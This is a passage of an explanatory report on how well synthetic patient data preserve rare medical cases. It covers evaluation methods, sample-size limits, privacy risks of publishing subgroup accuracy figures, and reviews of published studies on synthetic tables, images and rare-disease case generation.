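Sen and colleagues also show that a group doesn't have to be small to be at risk. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, spread evenly over ten cells of a table, and an analyst adds a variable with ten values. In one group, the existing variables fully predict the new one, so the members stay in ten cells of 100. In the other group, the new variable is unrelated to the rest, and the members scatter over 100 cells of ten. A rule that removes cells with fewer than 20 people would delete the second group completely and leave the first untouched.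 Sen and colleagues call this *subpopulation dispersal* and measure it by the *dispersal ratio*, the number of occupied cells after adding the variable divided by the number before. They proved a lower limit for it:

dispersal ratio ≥ 2^((1 − u)H(X) + H(F)) / |F|

H is entropy in bits, X is the new variable, F is the existing set of variables, and |F| is the number of possible combinations of their values. The number u runs from 0, when F gives no information about X, to 1, when F predicts X perfectly. In the example, the lower limit equals the actual ratio in both groups, which is 1 for the first and 10 for the second.

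When the researchers scored the four largest combinations of race and sex separately, the more dispersed groups generally scored worse. Some techniques did about equally well for every group, but several high scores came from copying the real data. On the variables they tested, no technique in the archive combined high accuracy, similar results across groups and negligible copying.

Other checks found faults that the score alone doesn't explain. ADSGAN's file contained no children. Decision trees and MST slightly exaggerated the link between high education and high income for Black women, which could hide a real disadvantage.

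The groups in this comparison were still large. The paper's *Supplemental Information* (2023) reports that the people in the largest file are 56% white and 22% Black, so the four largest groups, white and Black men and women, cover 78% of the records. American Indians, Alaska Natives and Native Hawaiians make up 3%, or about 800 people, which is still far more than the number of patients with torn aortas.

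Some evidence suggests that good generators keep rarer patterns. America's DataHub's *Creating and Validating Synthetic Data* describes a US government project in which synthetic versions of public survey files reproduced published research and captured "relatively rare phenomena with a high degree of precision". Users who compared the original and synthetic versions of a public dataset also got matching results in nearly all cases. But the project summary doesn't give the size of the rare groups or of the errors, and it reports a contractor's findings about its own work. The project also scored small groups separately to trace problems that overall scores had missed.

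### Checking images and asking experts

In November 2026, the statistician Yulia Gel and colleagues published a tool for deciding whether synthetic images can replace patient data in clinical trials of imaging devices. The tool combines statistics with computational topology, a branch of mathematics that describes shapes by features such as connected pieces and holes, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026). The team used it to compare synthetic mammograms with real patient data at different radiation doses. The team is now discussing with the US Food and Drug Administration how to adapt the tool to evaluate devices before and after they reach the market.

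Gel wants trials with synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as trials with real people. This is a better goal than visual resemblance, but a trial's conclusion usually concerns a device's average performance. A set of synthetic mammograms could lead to the right conclusion and still lack a type of tumour too rare to affect the result. The announcement doesn't describe a separate comparison of rare tumours, which would be needed to rule this out.

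Other tools have similar limits. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a method that compares real and synthetic scans by calculating confidence regions across the whole brain, but a lesion in 50 of 100,000 scans would hardly change the average at any point in the brain. *A knowledge-based method for detecting network-induced shape artifacts in synthetic images* (Deshpande, Lago and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect anatomically unrealistic shapes, which helps find bad images but not missing ones.

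Domain experts can notice errors that no formula covers, such as a wrong symptom or an implausible scan, but many studies ask them only to tell real images from synthetic ones. In *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment*, two clinicians each judged 20 images of the inner eyelid and were right 50% and 60% of the time. This is weak evidence that the images are indistinguishable, because 12 correct answers out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to 81%. In a larger test in *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), two radiology fellows reviewed 260 breast scans and could tell real from synthetic better than chance, although lesion shapes did not differ significantly between the two.

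Reviewing a random sample is a poor way to check rare cases. Even if all 50 torn aortas are in the synthetic file, a random sample of 260 visits has only a 12% chance of including one. Reviewers should see all the synthetic torn aortas, mixed with real ones, and look for specific features. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* warns that synthetic cases may look realistic but still get the tumour's margins or its response to treatment wrong. Reviewers can't examine a group that is missing, so experts should list the cases the file ought to contain before they see it.

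### Testing the model on real patients

A model trained on good synthetic data can still perform poorly. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* that a model can also learn its training data well and still fail at clinical tasks. The most direct test is to train the model on synthetic data and evaluate it on data from real patients.

Hernandez and colleagues train one set of models on synthetic data and another on real data, test both on the same real records, and average the differences in accuracy, recall and other measures. For rare cases, hospitals should instead report each model's subgroup recall, which is the share of a group's real cases that the model detects.

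If the model trained on real data detects three of the four pregnant patients with torn aortas and the one trained on synthetic data detects none, the synthetic data are the likely cause. If neither model detects any, better synthetic data might not have helped. Both models should be set to raise the same number of false alarms before they are compared, because a model can achieve perfect recall by flagging every patient.

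The test patients must be missing from the generator's source data as well as from the model's training data. Otherwise, the generator may have copied them, and the model will do better on them than on new patients. The hospitals have too few cases to set many aside permanently, but they can divide the visits into four parts, with one of the four pregnant patients in each. They then train the generator on three parts, train the model on its output and test the model on the fourth part, repeating this until every part has been used for testing once. The results measure how well the procedure works, but a final generator trained on all the visits may behave somewhat differently.

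#### Why a synthetic test set hides the fault

A synthetic test set is missing the same patients as the training data and distorts symptoms in the same way, so it can't reveal either problem. If every synthetic patient with a torn aorta has chest pain, a model can get perfect recall on a synthetic test by flagging only patients with chest pain. That model would miss real patients with a torn aorta but no chest pain, who make up 20% of cases according to Alter and colleagues.

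Synthetic tests can still be useful when researchers know exactly what they are varying. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) describes physics-based simulations that produce the same scan with a larger or smaller tumour, so researchers can check whether a model gets worse as the tumour shrinks. They could rarely get such scans from patients. One simulated trial also reproduced the results of a real comparison of two kinds of mammography in hundreds of women. But the paper sets stricter standards for synthetic test data than for synthetic training data, and a simulation can't test a model on a kind of tumour that its programmers left out.

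#### How many real cases a test needs

Even a perfect result means little if the test is very small. If a model's true miss rate is m, it detects all of n independent cases with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger tests, this is close to 3/n. The table also shows how many emergency visits the hospitals would need to find that many cases:

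| Real cases, none missed | Miss rate still possible | Visits needed, all torn aortas | Visits needed, pregnant patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| 50 | 6% | 100,000 | 1.25 million |
| 300 | 1% | 600,000 | 7.5 million |

A model that detects all four pregnant patients in a test set could still miss half of such patients in future. With 50 patients, the upper limit on the miss rate is 6% if the model misses none and about 9% if it misses one. Generating more synthetic patients doesn't change these limits, because they depend on the number of real patients.

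The limits in the table are valid only if the test cases resemble future patients. If doctors never diagnosed the most unusual torn aortas, those patients are missing from the test too, and the true miss rate could be higher than the limit.

### Repeating the synthesis

A generator can keep a rare group in one run and lose it in the next, because both its training and its output involve chance. Files drawn from one trained generator all share its omissions, so the hospitals have to retrain it several times and repeat the checks each time.

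Evaluators should report the worst run and the share of runs in which the rare group disappeared, as well as the average. If each file should contain four pregnant patients with torn aortas, but half contain eight and half contain none, the average prevalence ratio is still 1. The formula for missed cases applies here too. If the group survives in all ten runs, the generator could still lose it in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a loss.

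The hospitals also need to test the file they release, because an average over other runs doesn't show whether this one contains the group. If they choose the best of several files, they should use one set of real cases to choose it and another to report its accuracy, because otherwise part of the apparent improvement will be luck. Four cases are hardly enough to do both.

### Accuracy figures can reveal people

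Publishing detailed accuracy figures for tiny groups can undo the privacy protection synthetic data were meant to provide. If the hospitals publish a prevalence ratio of 0.5 for pregnant patients with torn aortas, anyone who counts two such patients in the synthetic file can work out that there are four in the source data.

Repeated tests can reveal individual patients' diagnoses. Suppose an outsider sends the hospitals two models that are identical except that only the second flags pregnant 31-year-olds who arrive by ambulance with back pain. If the second model has higher recall for pregnant patients with torn aortas, the hospitals have treated at least one patient with that profile who had a torn aorta. A neighbour who knows that a woman of this description went to the emergency department may learn her diagnosis from this result.

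Adding noise to the results protects patients' privacy but makes the results useless for tiny groups. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the published number of detected cases is off by at least two patients about 14% of the time. That changes recall by at least 4 percentage points for 50 torn aortas and by at least 50 points for the four pregnant patients.

Nobody has found a way to publish exact accuracy figures for a group of four confidential patients without disclosing something about them. The hospitals could pool their results with other hospitals, but that depends on finding more cases. They could merge pregnant patients with a larger group, but that hides the figure that matters. They could also show the figures only to a reviewer who promises secrecy, but other users would then have to trust the reviewer. NIST can publish detailed scores because its benchmark uses data that were already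 public.

### A test sequence

Most of this work falls to the hospitals, because only they have the real records. They could proceed as follows:

1. Before training the generator, ask doctors which cases would be most costly to miss, including combinations such as pregnancy and a torn aorta. Count the real examples of each.
2. Divide the real visits into parts for training and testing, and make sure that each part contains some of the rare cases. Keep the test cases away from the generator.
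3. Train the generator at least ten times. For every group on the list, record the prevalence ratio in each run and the number of runs in which the group disappears.
4. Compare the symptoms of the real and synthetic cases within each group, using coverage or the k-marginal score. Score a random sample of real records in the same way for reference. For groups too small to score, have doctors read every synthetic case.
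5. Train the downstream model once on synthetic data and once on real data. Set both to the same false-alarm rate and test them on the real cases held back in step 2.
6. Record the number of cases detected and the number tested in each group, along with the highest miss rate that the result still allows.
7. Check which of these figures the hospitals can publish without exposing a patient. For every other group on the list, tell users that no public evidence shows whether the model works on it.

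## What synthetic patient records keep and lose

Health services and research networks have been releasing synthetic patient records for years. El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, list examples from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, France and South Korea, including emergency-department records from NHS England. Several teams have compared synthetic records with the real ones they were based on. Averages and predictions of common outcomes were mostly close to those from the real records. Results for rare outcomes were worse, and many studies didn't examine them.

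### What usually survives

The largest recent test, *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026), used the diagnoses of 908,673 adults with diabetes from Andalusia, Spain. The generator, a dual adversarial autoencoder, compresses each patient's sequence of diagnoses into a short code and learns to produce realistic new sequences through adversarial training, as in a GAN. Each run produced 800,000 synthetic patients, and the team discarded about 12% for faults such as having no diabetes diagnosis.

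The team then trained models to predict, at the time of the diabetes diagnosis, who would later develop chronic kidney disease. The model trained on real data had an AUC of 0.73 on real patients held back for testing, and the one trained on synthetic data had 0.70. The two models also ranked the predictors in a similar order. Ortuño and colleagues describe the difference in AUC as a loss of about 4%, which is within a 5% limit that other researchers had suggested. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model trained on real data beat guessing by 0.23 and the one trained on synthetic data by 0.20, which is 13% less. This is still a good result for researchers who can't get the real records. However, chronic kidney disease is a common complication of diabetes, so we can't infer much from this result about rare ones.

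Older studies had similar results for large groups. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* (Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues, 2020) repeated five studies from a hospital in Haifa, Israel, on synthetic data from MDClone, a commercial system that draws synthetic patients from distributions estimated from the real records. One study compared how often two insulins, detemir and glargine, cause low blood sugar in patients with low levels of the blood protein albumin. Detemir caused it more often among 4,677 real patients and in all 1,000 synthetic datasets. Synthetic data can therefore preserve a drug's harmful effect, at least in a study of this size.

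MDClone also supplied synthetic data to the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which pools American health records. In *The National COVID Cohort Collaborative*, Foraker, Guo and colleagues (2021) compared 230,703 real patients who had tested positive with 230,650 synthetic ones. Both groups had a mean age of 41.6, and 13.8% of each had diabetes. A model trained on real data to predict hospital admission had an AUC of 0.814, and one trained on synthetic data had an AUC of 0.812. But the team tested the second model on synthetic patients, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would work on real ones.

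#### Combining several files

Medical researchers often want to estimate an effect, such as how much a bowel obstruction lowers a cancer patient's chance of survival. El Emam and colleagues tested whether synthetic data give the right answer. They drew 1,000 samples from each of three sources (a colon cancer trial, a Canadian health survey and a Danish cancer registry) and generated up to 20 synthetic files from every sample. They then averaged the estimates from m files and calculated the variance of the average as

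T = v̄ × (k/n + 1/m)

Here v̄ is the average variance the analysis reports for a single file, k is the number of records in each synthetic file and n is the number in the real one. The correct variance is twice v̄ with one synthetic file as long as the real one, and 1.1 times v̄ with ten such files. Longer files can't make the estimate more precise than the real data would. If each file is ten times as long, v̄ falls to about a tenth, but k/n rises to 10 and cancels the gain.

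Ten files from a generator based on decision trees gave estimates with almost no bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. A single file analysed without the correction gave misleading intervals. CTGAN, a GAN for tables, did poorly on some of the datasets, although El Emam and colleagues note that their version had limited tuning and handled missing values less well.

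Even the least common outcome in this test affected 12% of patients. As with Rubin's multiple files, combining the results can't restore a relationship that the generator left out.

#### A rare disease with its own registry

A disease that is rare in the population can still be common in the source data. *Privacy-preserving synthetic data from a national CIDP registry* (2026) used Italian records on CIDP, a rare nerve disease, to repeat a study that compared patients with matched people who didn't have the disease. The synthetic data reproduced the study's main findings, including a lower risk among people who ate more fish and rice. The only visible loss was slight smoothing in a few dietary variables with several levels. Patients with the disease make up a large share of the records in a study like this, so the generator has far more examples to learn from than it would in a general hospital's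 records.

### Errors below 5% prevalence

Ortuño and colleagues compared how often each of about 80 conditions occurred in the real and synthetic Andalusian data, and found that the relative error rose substantially for conditions affecting fewer than 5% of patients. They also give a looser cut-off of 1.3%, because the 5% cut-off excludes so many conditions. This suggests that the frequencies are most reliable for conditions above 5%, need checking between 1.3% and 5%, and call for the most caution below 1.3%.

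Even the lowest tier includes conditions with thousands of patients. In this cohort, 1.3% is nearly 12,000 people, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. The torn aortas in the emergency-department example are much rarer. They make up 0.05% of visits, one twenty-sixth of the looser cut-off of 1.3%.

The median score for how well the synthetic data preserved correlations was 0.97 out of 1, but some pairs of very uncommon conditions scored zero. Often the correlation had changed sign, so conditions that tend to occur together in real patients tended to occur apart in synthetic ones. A model trained on the synthetic data could then learn to treat a warning sign as reassuring. Ortuño and colleagues also found that the generator distorted the ratio of men to women for some rare conditions, including autism, which they interpret as partial mode collapse.

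#### Clinical unit tests

Ortuño and colleagues recommend *clinical unit tests*, which check whether synthetic data reproduce a known medical fact, much as a programmer's unit test checks whether one small part of a program does what it should. Their example is the difference between the sexes in how often doctors diagnose new conditions. In the real data, women have more new diagnoses in early adulthood and later life, and men have more between about 45 and 65.

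The team generated five synthetic files from the same real patients and measured how far each one departed from this pattern. The distances ranged from 0.25 to 0.64, while different random portions of the real data were about 0.01 apart. The file that departed furthest had the best score for preserving associations between pairs of variables. A producer who chose a file by that score would have released the one with the least plausible medical histories.

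Ortuño and colleagues advise producers to generate several files, check each tier of prevalence, and discard any file that fails a clinical unit test. For the emergency visits, one test could check that about a fifth of the synthetic patients with torn aortas have no chest pain, as Alter and colleagues reported for real patients. These tests can only check facts that somebody already knows and thinks to include. Ortuño and colleagues also accept that nobody can test every medical property separately.

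### Small numbers of serious outcomes

Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues (2026), in *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data*, tested a drug safety question on a much smaller dataset of 1,727 German patients. The patients had blood clots in their veins and were taking an anticoagulant along with a second kind of drug that prevents clots. The original study had compared deaths and major bleeding between patients on newer and older anticoagulants.

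The team made one synthetic version with software from the company MOSTLY AI and two anonymised versions, in which they merged, averaged or withheld real values. One anonymised version protected every column. The other protected only the columns that an attacker could plausibly use or that contained sensitive information. In the table, a *hazard ratio* above 1 means that the event happened at a higher rate with the newer drugs, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

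| | Original | Synthetic | Anonymised, selected columns | Anonymised, all columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,727 | 1,727 | 1,333 | 1,099 |
| Deaths, newer drugs | 49 | 48 | 26 | 20 |
| Deaths, older drugs | 14 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Hazard ratio for death | 1.26 (0.69–2.31) | 1.09 (0.61–1.92) | 2.05 (0.78–5.36) | 2.20 (0.51–9.52) |
| Major bleeds, newer drugs | 36 | 34 | 15 | 3 |
| Major bleeds, older drugs | 12 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
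| Hazard ratio for bleeding | 1.23 (0.64–2.38) | 2.15 (0.90–5.15) | 1.49 (0.49–4.51) | Not calculable |

The synthetic data kept far more of the deaths and bleeds than either anonymised version, and reproduced the result for deaths well. But the number of bleeds with the older drugs fell from 12 to 6, which made the newer drugs look more than twice as likely to cause bleeding than the older ones. Neither the original study nor the synthetic data showed a significant difference in bleeding, so the formal conclusion would be the same, but a reader who overlooked this might start to worry about the newer drugs.

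The missing bleeds may be due to chance, since a generator that had learned the true rate perfectly would still produce six or fewer bleeds in a group of this size about 6% of the time. The team analysed only one synthetic file, so chance and a systematic fault are hard to tell apart. Halilovic and colleagues see some merit in the way anonymisation fails, because losing records widens the confidence intervals and readers can see that the estimates are less certain. The synthetic file still had 1,727 patients, and its interval for bleeding widened less.

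Fewer than five of the real patients had a record of obesity, and all three methods removed this characteristic completely from the protected versions. The MOSTLY AI software groups rare categories together before training, to protect the people in them. If the hospitals used it and had four cases of torn aorta in pregnancy under a separate diagnosis code, the generator's training data might not include that code.

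An older example comes from one of the Haifa studies, which compared kidney injury after MRI and CT scans in patients who had received a contrast agent. Results were consistent for the 12,592 CT patients. There were only 718 MRI patients, with 18 to 21 kidney injuries in each subgroup that the team examined. Among MRI patients with diabetes, all five synthetic datasets underestimated the injury rate. If the generator were equally likely to err in either direction, all five errors would fall on the same side only one time in 16, so the fault may well be systematic. Reiner Benaim and colleagues point out that the synthetic estimates still fell within the confidence intervals of the real ones, but with so few injuries, those intervals are wide enough to allow large errors.

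### What censoring removed from the COVID data

MDClone protects patients with unusual characteristics by replacing values that only a few patients share, such as a particular postal area, with the word "censored". It also leaves out extreme numbers.

Reiner Benaim and colleagues were able to separate the effect of censoring from that of small samples when they calculated what proportion of patients on blood thinners had also received a drug to protect the stomach. In subgroups that needed no censoring, the synthetic proportions were essentially identical to the real ones, even when the subgroup was small. In two small groups of surgical patients that did need censoring, the error ranged from −10.5 to +8.5 percentage points across 1,000 synthetic datasets. The team advises researchers to request as few variables as possible and to use yes-or-no categories, because each extra detail makes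 more patients unusual enough to censor.

Postal codes are a very detailed variable. Thomas, Foraker and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstrating an approach for evaluating synthetic geospatial and temporal epidemiologic data utility*, checked what happened to them in the N3C data:

| | Original | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| COVID tests | 1,854,968 | 1,854,950 |
| Deaths | 2,032 | 2,032 |
| Postal areas with at least one test | 17,041 | 5,819 |
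| Postal areas with a positive test | 6,660 | 1,798 |
| Postal areas with a hospital admission | 3,132 | 1,515 |
| Postal areas with a death | 831 | 16 |

The synthetic data closely matched the real national curves of tests, cases and deaths, and the curves for the most heavily tested areas. It also had exactly the right number of deaths. But it was missing 66% of the postal areas and 98% of the areas where somebody had died. A health official could use it to follow the epidemic across the country but not to find out where people were dying.

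The missing areas averaged only 2.9 tests each, or about 32,500 in total. At the national rate, that many tests would include about 36 deaths, far too few to explain why 815 areas no longer had one. MDClone must therefore have removed the location of many deaths in areas it otherwise kept, or moved those deaths elsewhere. The 831 areas averaged fewer than three deaths each, so a record that combined a particular place with a death was unusual.

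The loss fell mainly on rural areas. Patients whose areas MDClone censored lived in places with a median population of 7,935, compared with 28,479 for other patients, and were about five years older. Rural areas were already scarce in the real data because most patients lived near the hospitals that contributed records. Health agencies often withhold counts below ten in ordinary statistics too, so a conventional release might have had similar gaps.

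Within the areas that remained, monthly counts were too high where the true count was zero and tended to be too low elsewhere. Thomas and colleagues compare this with the 2020 Census, where the ban on negative numbers had the same effect. Removing extreme values also had a benefit, because it greatly reduced the effect of an error in the real data, a hospital stay of about minus 120 years.

Synthetic data can match the national total in one dataset and miss it in another. In the dataset that Foraker and colleagues used to describe patients with positive tests, deaths fell from 1,133 in the real records to 1,008 in the synthetic ones. Random sampling would rarely cause a shortfall of more than about 70. Censoring may be responsible, since a death can make a record unusual. Foraker and colleagues also found that the estimated effect of body mass index on hospital admission changed direction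 in the synthetic data, although the effect was small in both versions.

### Simulated patients without complications

Synthea, a free program, creates patients from rules instead of real records. Its programmers write modules for different conditions, based on health statistics and clinical guidelines, and the program simulates each patient's life. Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, compared nearly 1.2 million simulated residents of Massachusetts with published figures:

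| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Had the recommended screening for bowel cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% |
| High blood pressure under control | 0% (0 of 241,311) | 74.5% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for a flare-up of COPD, a lung disease | 0.7% (3 of 409) | 7.0% |
| Complications after a hip or knee replacement | 0% (0 of 207) | 2.9% |

The simulated population had about the right mix of ages and sexes. Its screening rate was too low for Massachusetts but close to the national figure of 69.8%. Its patients received realistic care but often had unrealistic outcomes. Three of the 409 lung patients died, whereas the real rate would have produced about 29 deaths. A looser definition, which counted any admission of someone with the disease, raised the death rate to around 5%, though the paper gives both 4.7% and 5.7%.

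Even in a sample as small as these 207 joint replacements, the chance of seeing no complications at the real rate would be only 0.2%. Synthea's rules seem to explain why there were none. The official measure counts eight kinds of complication, but Chen and colleagues found a code for only one of them, pneumonia, in the program. They also argue that Synthea assumes doctors follow the guidelines, whereas real doctors often depart from them.

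Synthea's rare outcomes are missing because nobody wrote them in. The program has no source patients to protect and no training that favours common cases, so those causes of loss don't apply. A programmer can add a complication without risking patients' privacy if someone knows how often it happens and to whom. The figures describe the program as it was in 2019, and later versions may do better.

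### Which patients the generator gets wrong

*The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Qi and colleagues, 2021) examined three synthetic datasets from earlier published studies, all generated by HealthGAN, a GAN for health records. One was a synthetic copy of intensive-care records, made to repeat a study of race and death within 30 days. The copy had reproduced the study's results, but the odds of finding a patient who had died were less than 80% of the odds in the real records, and the same was true for Black patients.

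The other two datasets show that synthetic data can get a group's size right and still represent its members poorly. In a synthetic version of an American survey of how people spend their time, nearly every group defined by age and sex had about the right share of the records, but sleep patterns were much less accurate for people aged 75 and over than for young people. A synthetic version of insurance claims for children with autism reproduced changes in diagnoses over time well for white children but poorly for Asian children, including changes in seizure diagnoses.

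Bhanot and colleagues point out that the generator has no information about which characteristics define a group that matters, so it treats them like any other column. They presented their measures as a starting point, but few researchers have followed them. Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, reviewed 37 studies published from 2019 to 2025 and found that only six reported an explicit fairness evaluation.

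### Rare dangers and warnings to users

The insurance, Haifa, N3C, intensive-care and Synthea studies include deaths or serious complications, but their comparisons mostly show whether the synthetic data contained the right number of these events or gave the right estimate of a risk. None of the studies trained a model to detect a rare, dangerous condition and then reported how many real cases it found, which is what the hospitals in the example need to know. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* (2026) notes that models trained only on real data also tend to miss very rare outcomes such as stroke. A test of detection should therefore include a model trained only on real data for comparison.

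In the review by Castagno and colleagues, adding synthetic records to real ones often improved predictions of rare outcomes. But 34 of the 37 studies used only internal validation, so they don't show whether the improvement would carry over to another hospital. The team screened 500 articles and found no study that had retested a published synthetic health dataset in the real world.

The comparisons also have some commercial ties. An MDClone employee co-wrote both N3C studies, the insurance study lists MOSTLY AI among its affiliations, and the study by El Emam and colleagues lists Replica Analytics, a company in the same business. These ties don't seem to have kept unfavorable results out of the papers, since the insurance study reports the missing bleeds and the N3C studies report the missing postal areas.

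The papers do give users clear warnings:

- **Andalusian diabetes data:** Ortuño and colleagues write that the data suit research on common diseases but may be of limited use for rare ones.
- **Insurance claims:** Halilovic and colleagues recommend small protected datasets for planning studies and developing methods, and the original data for clinical evidence.
- **N3C data:** Thomas and colleagues advise anyone studying areas with fewer than ten tests to apply for the restricted real data, or to request a synthetic version with larger postal areas. They add that nobody had published an evaluation of how well this synthetic dataset protects privacy.
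- **Haifa hospital data:** Reiner Benaim and colleagues suggest using synthetic results to form hypotheses and then testing those on real patients.

Someone who downloads a file may never read the paper about it. MDClone puts one warning in the data, the word "censored", and reports to users how much of each variable it has censored. Nothing in the data marks a changed correlation or a missing bleed. The Andalusian team offers a more direct safeguard through CAMDA, an international conference that runs a contest with synthetic records. Contestants develop their models on synthetic patients, and the models can then be tested on the real ones.

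## Medical models trained on generated images, texts and cases

Studies of synthetic patient tables rarely test whether a model finds a rare, dangerous condition. Studies of generated images and case descriptions come closer to testing this, because many train a diagnostic model and measure how well it works. Replacing real images with generated ones usually makes the model worse, while adding generated images to real ones usually helps a little. The clearest benefit for rare cases came when one team deliberately wrote such cases from published facts about each disease.

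### What 160 imaging studies found

*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies, published from January 2020 to September 2025, in which researchers generated medical images, such as X-rays or MRI scans, and trained a model on them. About three-quarters of the studies used GANs and only 28 used diffusion models, so the results mostly apply to an older kind of generator.

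Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones. The drop was large in *segmentation*, where a model outlines an organ or a tumour. The usual score for this task is the *Dice coefficient*:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area marked by the model + area marked by the expert)

Dice scores range from 0, for an outline that misses the target completely, to 1, for a perfect outline. With synthetic-only training, the median change in Dice was −10.2%, which would lower a score of 0.80 to 0.72.

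Adding synthetic images to the real ones gave better results:

| Measure | What it means | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged patients who have the disease | +7.8% |
| Recall | Share of patients with the disease whom the model flags | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | +4.3% |
| AUC | Chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one | +4.0% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom the model clears | +1.5% |
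| Dice | Overlap between the model's outline and the expert's | +1.2% |

These are relative changes, so a 5.3% increase in recall could mean a rise from 75% to 79%. Precision and recall here measure the diagnostic model's performance, not the generator's.

#### Rare findings inside the averages

The review's main results don't separate rare findings from common ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with a disease have a rare form of it. A model trained on real images detects 750 of the 950 common cases and 25 of the 50 rare ones, so its recall is 77.5%. A second model, trained on both real and synthetic images, detects 816 common cases and no rare ones. Its recall is 81.6%, which is 5.3% higher, the same as the median improvement in the review.

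A high Dice score can hide a similar loss within a single scan. If a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 20, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one still scores 0.99.

#### How reliable the studies are

Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias. They had some concerns about 67 and serious concerns about 33. These ratings are uncertain, because the two reviewers gave the same rating only 55% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

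Statistical reporting was the weakest area. More than 80% of the studies left out the sample size, the uncertainty of the results, or both. The review therefore couldn't give larger studies more weight, and a study that reported several results could count several times in a median. Some studies also did not clearly separate the data used to build the generator from the test data, which can make the diagnostic model look better than it is.

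The medians compare mixed training with training on real images alone. They don't measure whether generated images help more than flipped and rotated copies of the real ones, which developers can make with almost no effort.

#### Results that differ from the median

Some models did well with very few real images. The review excluded microscopy. In that field, *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* tested classifiers for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) and for acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), a subtype that can cause fatal bleeding. The researchers replaced the real training images with synthetic ones, 10% at a time, until none were real. Accuracy and AUC on real patients changed little as the synthetic share rose.

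This task was easier than finding 50 torn aortas among 100,000 visits. The classifiers were pre-trained, so they didn't have to learn everything from the synthetic images. APL was also one of the categories the researchers wanted to distinguish, so they would have noticed if it had been missing.

*Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* reports that generated bone scans helped models work on new patients when real data were limited. But the comparison model, trained on 181 real scans, had an AUC of 0.44 in the internal test and between 0.49 and 0.63 on four other groups of patients. These scores are close to chance (0.5), so almost any useful training data would have improved the model.

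Even researchers optimistic about generated images don't assume the images cover rare findings. *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…*, an editorial on synthetic images of bowel polyps, suggests using them to train doctors but lists rare and difficult lesions among the things the generator still has to learn. It calls for much stricter validation before anyone uses such images to train detection software.

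### Writing rare cases from known facts

A generator trained on the same scans as the diagnostic model adds no new information about a rare disease. That information has to come from another source, such as more images or medical knowledge.

Ktena and colleagues took the first approach in 2024, in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained generators on images with diagnostic labels and on unlabelled images, which are easier to collect, and then generated images of particular conditions and groups. Adding these to the real training images made diagnosis more accurate for under-represented groups.

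*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* took the second approach. The model, called RaDaR, reads a description of a patient and suggests up to five rare diseases. Its training data included 49,170 real published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. For each synthetic case, the team followed these steps:

1. Look up the disease in Orphanet, a reference database that lists the symptoms of rare diseases and labels them by frequency, for example "very frequent".
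2. Choose up to three of the common symptoms as the core of the case.
3. Include each remaining symptom with a probability based on its frequency label.
4. Make the case less tidy by replacing some symptoms with vaguer terms, swapping in a few from similar diseases, and dropping some from long lists.
5. Ask the language model GPT-4o to write the case without telling it the name of the disease.
6. Tell it the name and have it correct any implausible details.

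Hiding the name in the fifth step makes the language model less likely to describe a typical patient. The variety comes from the database, and the language model mainly turns a list of symptoms into prose.

#### What the synthetic cases added

The team measured the effect of the synthetic data on a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version of the model, counting an answer as correct if the right disease was among the five suggestions. Adding synthetic cases raised accuracy by 7.31 percentage points for diseases with the fewest real training cases and by 7.32 points for diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. The two groups contain largely the same diseases, so the second figure adds little independent support.

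A model trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.08%, compared with 37.58% for one trained only on real cases. The usual result with medical images is very different. One likely reason is that the synthetic cases covered diseases missing from the real training cases. The full training data also contained more than twice as many synthetic cases as real ones, so some of the benefit may come from quantity.

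The test was much better suited to rare cases than an ordinary random sample. The main test set had 12,938 real cases covering 3,727 diseases, with no more than three cases per disease, so common diseases couldn't dominate the average. If a disease had three or fewer real cases, all of them went into the test set, and the model had no real examples of that disease to learn from.

Adding synthetic cases kept improving accuracy, but each addition helped less. When the team varied the number from 1 to 30 per disease, accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of cases raised to the power of 0.082. Doubling the cases therefore improved accuracy by about 6% in relative terms, and going from 1 to 30 improved it by about a third. On records from outside hospitals, doubling improved accuracy by about 4%, though that estimate is much less certain.

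#### Limits of the method

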